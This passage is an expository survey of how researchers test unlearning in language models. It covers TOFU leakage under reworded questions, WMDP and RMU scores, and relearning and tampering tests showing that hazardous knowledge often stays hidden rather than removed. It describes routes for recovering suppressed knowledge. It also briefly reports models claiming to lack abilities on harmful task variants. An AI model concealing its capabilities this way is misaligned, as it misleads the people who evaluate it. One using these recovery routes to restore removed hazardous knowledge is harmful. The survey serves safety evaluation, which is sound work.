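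Refusals are again shallow. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the average depth was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.04 for book titles and 0.03 for people's names.

A method can also erase a fact internally without making the model resemble one that never saw it. Lee and colleagues scored each method on how closely its membership-inference results matched the reference model's, with 1 as a perfect match. UNDIAL, which retrains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, removed more of the knowledge than NPO, which trains the model to disfavour the original answers. Their depth scores were 0.87 and 0.62. But UNDIAL left a much more obvious sign of the removal, with a match of only 0.09 compared with NPO's 0.88.

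Forgetting too much causes the same problem. In Dorna and colleagues' results, gradient difference scored 0.97 for removing memorized answers, far above the reference model's 0.31. It scored almost zero for privacy because the resulting model behaved so differently from the reference model.

Unsurprisingly, then, rankings of unlearning methods are unstable. Both papers rank the same eight methods on TOFU by combining memorization, privacy and general usefulness. The two rankings order 13 of the 28 pairs of methods the same way and 12 the opposite way. The other three pairs are tied in the 2025 results. AltPO ranked first in 2026 but scored only 0.15 in 2025, when the top method scored 0.53. Some of this difference probably comes from how researchers choose each method's settings. Lee and colleagues considered privacy when choosing settings, but Dorna and colleagues did not, because measuring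 it requires a reference model that a developer wouldn't normally have.

### When changed questions bring facts back

A model can also match the reference on a standard test and still give the answers it was meant to forget. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reports a study of this gap. Microsoft Research summarises the study in a post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026).

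Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all of TOFU and then had it unlearn two authors, covered by 40 questions. They measured success with Forget Quality, the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and the reference model. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. A second language model then rewrote the questions in eight ways, such as multiple choice, role-play and sentences to complete, and revised those that failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

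| Method | Forget Quality | Responses that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

Forget Quality barely distinguishes SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, from the reference, yet SimNPO leaked nearly as often as the model that had unlearned nothing. RMU, which scrambles the internal states for the chosen facts, did worst on both measures.

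Even fairly direct versions of the questions produced leaks between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, more than multiple choice did for any method. Much of the gap may therefore come from Forget Quality itself, which relies on Truth Ratio. Truth Ratio compares the likelihoods of prepared answers and does not measure what the model writes. With only 40 questions, the statistical test can also easily miss a real difference, although three of the methods still scored above 0.94 with 400 questions.

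Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers scored these answers by word overlap instead of using the judge. If the correct answers stayed in English, an answer in a different script would share no words with them, which could explain why the rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were all exactly zero.

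The leak rates probably overstate how much knowledge survives. When a person checked ten responses, the judge was right about seven. In one error, the judge gave 0.74 to a response that described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Some facts are also easy to guess, such as the paper's main example of a leak, that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

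Other responses can't be guesses, such as one model's almost word-for-word repetition of a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style. Some of the information clearly survived, but the study doesn't report the leak rate for a model never trained on the authors, so we can't tell how far below 73% a fully successful erasure would score.

The test also must not supply the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that results vary greatly from task to task, and that some evaluations add so much new information that they teach the model the facts again. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by having a model that had never been trained on TOFU write the questions. But one of TOFU's own questions, about how an author's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work, reveals the answer to another question about him.

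## Testing the removal of hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is information that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The single-fact format is poorly suited to testing its removal. Breaking into a computer network, for example, requires knowing many facts and procedures, and there is no new answer the model should give instead. A complete list of the facts to remove would also be dangerous to write down.

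Even one ordinary fact can be hard to remove cleanly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When they interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Removing a fact can therefore produce an unintended but plausible wrong answer.

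Much hazardous knowledge also has good uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* cites cybersecurity, which helps people repair weaknesses as well as exploit them, and virology, which can lead to a vaccine or a deadly pathogen. A test of removal therefore has to check whether useful, closely related knowledge survives.

### WMDP: testing the knowledge around the hazard

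The usual benchmark is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, which cost over $200,000 to produce. Of these, 1,987 concern cybersecurity, 408 concern chemistry and the rest concern biology. Specialists worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about the knowledge needed at each stage of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

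The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests hazardous knowledge indirectly, because publishing the most dangerous questions would help attackers. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. This approach rests on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the more dangerous kind.

Li and colleagues argue that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The first claim holds only if a low score reflects missing knowledge.

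### How RMU lowers the score

The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which later studies often use as a baseline. RMU disrupts the model's internal state whenever the text is about a hazardous subject, rather than training the model to give a different answer.

Let $h(t)$ be the state at a chosen layer when the model processes token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the state of the original model. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and keeps it fixed. It then minimises

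$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\left\|h(t_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\right\|^2}_{\text{hazardous text}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\left\|h(t_{\text{keep}}) - h_0(t_{\text{keep}})\right\|^2}_{\text{ordinary text}},$$

averaged over the tokens of each kind of text. The first term pushes the state for hazardous text towards the meaningless vector $c\,u$, whose length depends on $c$. Later layers then have trouble making sense of it. The second term keeps the state for ordinary text close to the original, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

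Li and colleagues trained on hazardous and ordinary text rather than on the WMDP questions, since a developer can't list every hazardous fact in advance. The hazardous text came from research papers for biology and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for cybersecurity. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They left chemistry out because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

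Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25%, the score for random guessing, while general ability stays the same. The table gives WMDP and MMLU scores as percentages. MMLU tests academic subjects, and MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are earlier unlearning methods.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
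| Zephyr, 7B | None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr, 7B | LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr, 7B | SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr, 7B | SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr, 7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi, 34B | None | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi, 34B | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral, 8x7B | None | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral, 8x7B | RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

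RMU is clearly the best of the four methods on Zephyr. Two measures of the same model can disagree badly. With LLMU, for example, the model's conversation score fell to 1.00, but it still answered almost 60% of the biology questions correctly.

RMU's main side effect barely shows in the average MMLU score. Scores changed little on college biology and college computer science but fell sharply on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge. MMLU has nearly 60 subjects, so losing 25 points in each of two subjects lowers an equally weighted average by less than one point. RMU lowered Zephyr's overall score by one point.

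Researchers still use this test. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both measure the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and both still use Zephyr. *UnlearningSoup* also combines the two WMDP scores into one number:

$$\text{Forget Acc} = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{Bio Acc})^2 + (\text{Cyber Acc})^2}{2}}.$$

In the table, Zephyr's score falls from 54.7 before RMU to 29.7 after it. A lower score is better only down to 25, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. A model that scored 5% would be avoiding the right answers, which it could hardly do without information about which ones were right.

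### What a score of 25% leaves open

A model can score close to 25% without guessing at random. On the biology questions, a model that guessed at random would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 19 of 20 attempts. For cybersecurity, which has more questions, the range is 23.1% to 26.9%. After RMU, Zephyr scores above the range in both subjects.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four, and $k$ is the share it knows, its accuracy is

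$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, Zephyr could answer 52% of the biology questions without guessing before RMU and 8% afterwards. For cybersecurity, the share fell from 25% to 4%. The original model therefore had fairly little cybersecurity knowledge to lose, and about four in ten of its correct answers on that subject may have been lucky guesses. The estimate is rough, since a model can often rule out one or two implausible options even when it can't identify the right one.

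A more serious problem is that a model can score exactly 25% and still retain all the knowledge the test covers. A model that always chose "C" would score about 25% if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The choice of letter also depends on only one token, and an unlearning method can disrupt that choice without removing the underlying knowledge. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this might look for the Eiffel Tower. For the last column, the prompt contains no options, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answers themselves.

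| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the answer as text |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rome | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| B. Paris | 0.25 | 0.090 |
| C. London | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| D. Madrid | 0.23 | 0.003 |

The model chooses London, so its answer counts as wrong. But without the answer letters, it assigns Paris nine times the probability of any other option.

A model's accuracy can also fall to chance without any unlearning. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question stated that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The model still had the knowledge, and suppressing a single internal feature linked to refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. Goel and colleagues describe the work as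 preliminary, but the basic result needs little interpretation.

Something similar happens outside multiple-choice tests. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that its models sometimes claimed to lack an ability when given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do. A tester who believed these claims would wrongly conclude that the models lacked the knowledge.

A low score might not mean that the knowledge had been removed, so Li and colleagues ran two further checks on RMU. They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recover the right answers from the model's internal states. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They then used an automated attack to search for prompts that would make the model answer one question from each of the two areas. The attack succeeded quickly on the original Yi model but had not succeeded on the RMU version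 after more than seven hours.

They concluded from the probes that RMU does more than hide information superficially. Later in the paper, they suggest more cautiously that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. This caution seems right, because RMU scrambles internal states, and a probe that reads those states should find little, whatever the weights still contain. Two questions are also far too few to establish resistance to attack. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that human-written prompts have since extracted hazardous information from RMU models, even though many automated attacks failed.

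### Training on some facts to recover others

A relearning test trains the model a little further and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. Its weakness is that training on the removed facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger add that a relearning time can't be interpreted without a baseline. If accuracy returns after 100 training steps, the tester still needs to know how many steps a model that never learned the facts would take.

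Testers can check whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. Suppose a developer tries to remove the dates of 100 historical events from a model. The tester then trains the model on 80 of the dates and asks about the other 20. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so a model that has lost all 100 dates should still be guessing about the remaining 20. If it answers correctly, those dates must still have been in the model, and the training only undid whatever was hiding them.

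The standard behind this test is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the finished weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, whichever year is correct. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the true answer, the condition is

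$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented people's birthdays. Each test used 628 facts for training and held out 157. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training the model on every wrong option for each question. The third is the closest to an ordinary edit that replaces a true fact with a false one. They chose settings with which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

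Before the extra training, RMU and gradient difference seemed to work well. Training on wrong answers lowered accuracy less, so replacing the facts was the weakest of the three approaches even by the ordinary measure. After the extra training, all three recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. The measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same training}}.$$

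This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge survives, because guessing alone gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, complete erasure would give a recovery rate of 42%, not zero. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of 52.8%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing lowers the recovered share to 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

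Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Even when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, the extra training recovered most of the supposedly forgotten years. A model can therefore do badly on all the questions and still retain the facts.

Two checks make the result more convincing. A model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the rest, so the training itself teaches very little about them. Deeb and Roger also built a model that hid birthdays without losing them. They stored the birthdays in one half of its layers and applied unlearning only to the other half. Accuracy on those birthdays rose from 35% before the extra training to 83% after it, so the test can detect hidden knowledge in at least one case where the researchers knew it was there.

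Birthdays also produced the one clear exception. When the model had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result suggests that a method that passes a benchmark such as TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, may fail to remove virology that a model learned from thousands of documents in pretraining.

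The test can show that knowledge survives, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the others. The test also requires independent facts, and skills don't divide into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger had to leave skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP, although the ability to carry out a procedure may be the most dangerous part of a model's knowledge.

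### Tampering with the model as a test

Relearning is one kind of tampering test, in which the tester changes the model's weights or internal states and then checks what the model can do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared six such tests with five that change only the prompt, across a range of methods for removing harmful abilities. They found that a very small amount of further training undid leading unlearning methods.

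Their other main finding was that the success of tampering predicted the success of prompt-based attacks that weren't used to make the prediction, and tended to overestimate it. This matters even for models whose weights stay private. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so failing to find one that produces a harmful answer doesn't prove that none exists. By tampering with its own model, a developer can get a cautious estimate of what users might eventually manage with prompts.

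Some methods aim to make further training harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of them, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After searching more widely for suitable training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model. This is a reason to distrust any claim of resistance based on a single way of retraining.

### The neuron study of public WMDP models

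In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (23 November 2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material behind WMDP. Both worked with Anthropic, Shone through its Fellows programme. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

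Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers as text, as in the second column of numbers for the Eiffel Tower. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. These figures come from ifeng.

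In any likelihood comparison, the top-ranked answer may still be too improbable for the model to write. Wording can also favour the right answer. A model that originally picked some answers because they sounded more like a textbook might keep picking them after losing the facts. However, guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, so "most" is well above chance. Testing a model that never saw the material would show how much of that gap comes from wording.

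Not all of the remaining nine models count as successes. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first in only 32% to 47% of cases. Reversing one part of the change that unlearning had made inside the models raised the share to between 72% and 84%. If both sets of figures cover the same questions, unlearning had hidden the knowledge more thoroughly in some of the nine than in the other 14. In several models, restoring the earlier behaviour of a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons put some suppressed answers back in first place.

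ifeng describes two ways in which the models hid what they knew. In one group, text about cybersecurity acted like a trigger that disrupted the model's later computation, which is how RMU is designed to work. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test belonged to this group. In the other, which included gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seemed to take shape in the middle layers and then lose out near the end. The first kind may be particularly good at passing a multiple-choice test, because the question itself sets off the disruption.

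These results agree with Deeb and Roger's, even though Deeb and Roger trained the models further and this study mostly compared probabilities and changed internal activity. The results also fit the earlier evidence that unlearning methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept, and the leaks that Microsoft Research describes when questions change. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual test.

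### Evidence that deeper removal is possible

Some methods hide knowledge more than others, and some evidence suggests that the choice of which weights to train matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of making this choice. Many methods look for parts of the model that affect the final answer, but Guo and colleagues targeted the layers where a model appears to look up facts about a subject, before other layers extract the answer and put it into words.

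On facts about athletes and facts from CounterFact, edits to these lookup layers held up better than the alternatives when the question's format changed. They were also harder to reverse by relearning and caused fewer side effects. A sensible explanation for why so many other methods fail is that their training changes only the later step that turns a stored fact into an answer, so the model can still reach the fact by other routes.

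The finding and Hase and colleagues' result that causal tracing hardly helps to choose a layer for editing can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts a change in the answer to the edited prompt, while Guo and colleagues chose layers by their role in recall and tested whether the change lasted. An edit can easily change the answer at a layer where the change would not last. But an athlete's sport is a single fact with a known answer. It is much less clear that anyone could find the lookup layers for a laboratory procedure, whose steps draw on a good deal of ordinary biology.

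Models that never learned hazardous material give the clearest picture of what a real absence of that knowledge looks like. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted relearning the material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

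A filtered model is close to the reference model needed to test for the fourth meaning of erasure described earlier. Its relearning curve shows how quickly accuracy rises when the knowledge has to come from the new text. If an unlearned model's accuracy returns far more quickly than that, the model still contains something that helps it relearn. Filtering is never perfect, so the reference model may contain a little of the knowledge, but it is a much better standard than a score of 25%.

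Filtering hazardous information out of training data also has limits as protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Li and colleagues had objected that an attacker can put filtered information back by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* found that this took much more training than undoing an unlearning method, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that has already been trained. Anthropic has experimented with filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its own training data.

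A third approach is to plan for removal during training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in separate modules, which a developer can switch off for most users and on for trusted ones. Testers must then check whether the rest of the model also learned that knowledge, and a relearning test with the modules off is well suited to this.

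### Matching the test to the access

How much hidden knowledge matters depends on what people can do with the model. Deeb and Roger make a similar point by pairing each measure with a type of attack, and the table adapts their idea to four kinds of access.

| Access | Main concern | Most useful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through a service | The model reveals something by accident | Direct questions and rewordings, with free generation |
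| Determined misuse through a service | One of many attempts succeeds | Changed formats, added context, repeated samples, and tampering tests as a cautious guide |
| Fine-tuning through a service | A customer's training data brings the knowledge back | Relearning tests on the service as customers will use it |
| Released weights | Anyone can retrain or alter the model without supervision | Relearning on held-out facts, internal tests, comparison with a filtered model |

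Suppressing an answer is useful when users can reach a model only through a service, because the developer controls the weights, can add filters and can notice repeated attempts. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation. They propose that the developer apply unlearning just before making a model available, including after any fine-tuning by customers. Knowledge that remains in the weights does little harm if no prompt can reach it, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal. They worry, however, that testers overestimate how hard an answer is to reach.

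Reworded questions matter most in testing the removal of hazardous knowledge, and testers should grade the model's written answers as well as its multiple-choice answers. The strictest useful rule comes from deletion tests, which count the removal as failed if any of many attempts produces a correct answer.

Once a model's weights are released, its failure to answer hazardous questions is much weaker evidence of safety. Someone can retrain the model in private, with no filter and no limit on the number of attempts, and the developer can't withdraw it. If retraining quickly restores the knowledge, the model is not much safer than one that answers every hazardous question. A test should therefore compare the effort needed to restore the knowledge with the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

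Scores from ordinary editing benchmarks are still useful, but they mean different things for a service and for released weights. Efficacy here is the fall in accuracy or probability on the hazardous questions themselves. For a service, it measures something users will notice. For released weights, it is mainly useful as a quick first check. If a model still scores high on WMDP after unlearning, the method has failed and there is no need to run a relearning test, while a low score only means that more demanding tests are worth running.

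A removal has no new consequences for ripple tests to check, so the useful criteria are those that test whether the removed fact can still be reached by another name or through a chain of other facts. When a model is offered as a service, a patient user might piece together a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, just as someone can work out Harry Potter's school from his house. These tests add less when users have the weights, because they then have easier options than asking a long chain of questions. The tests can still show that a method removed isolated statements but left everything needed to work them out.

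Specificity scores expose methods that pass a forgetting test only by ruining the model, but they shouldn't be reported as an average over all subjects, which can hide losses in particular ones. RMU's losses in virology and computer security affect students, doctors and people who defend networks. A service can reduce this harm by giving approved users the original model, as Li and colleagues propose. A developer who releases weights publicly can't do the same, because anyone could download the original. The losses in the safer version therefore affect all its legitimate users.
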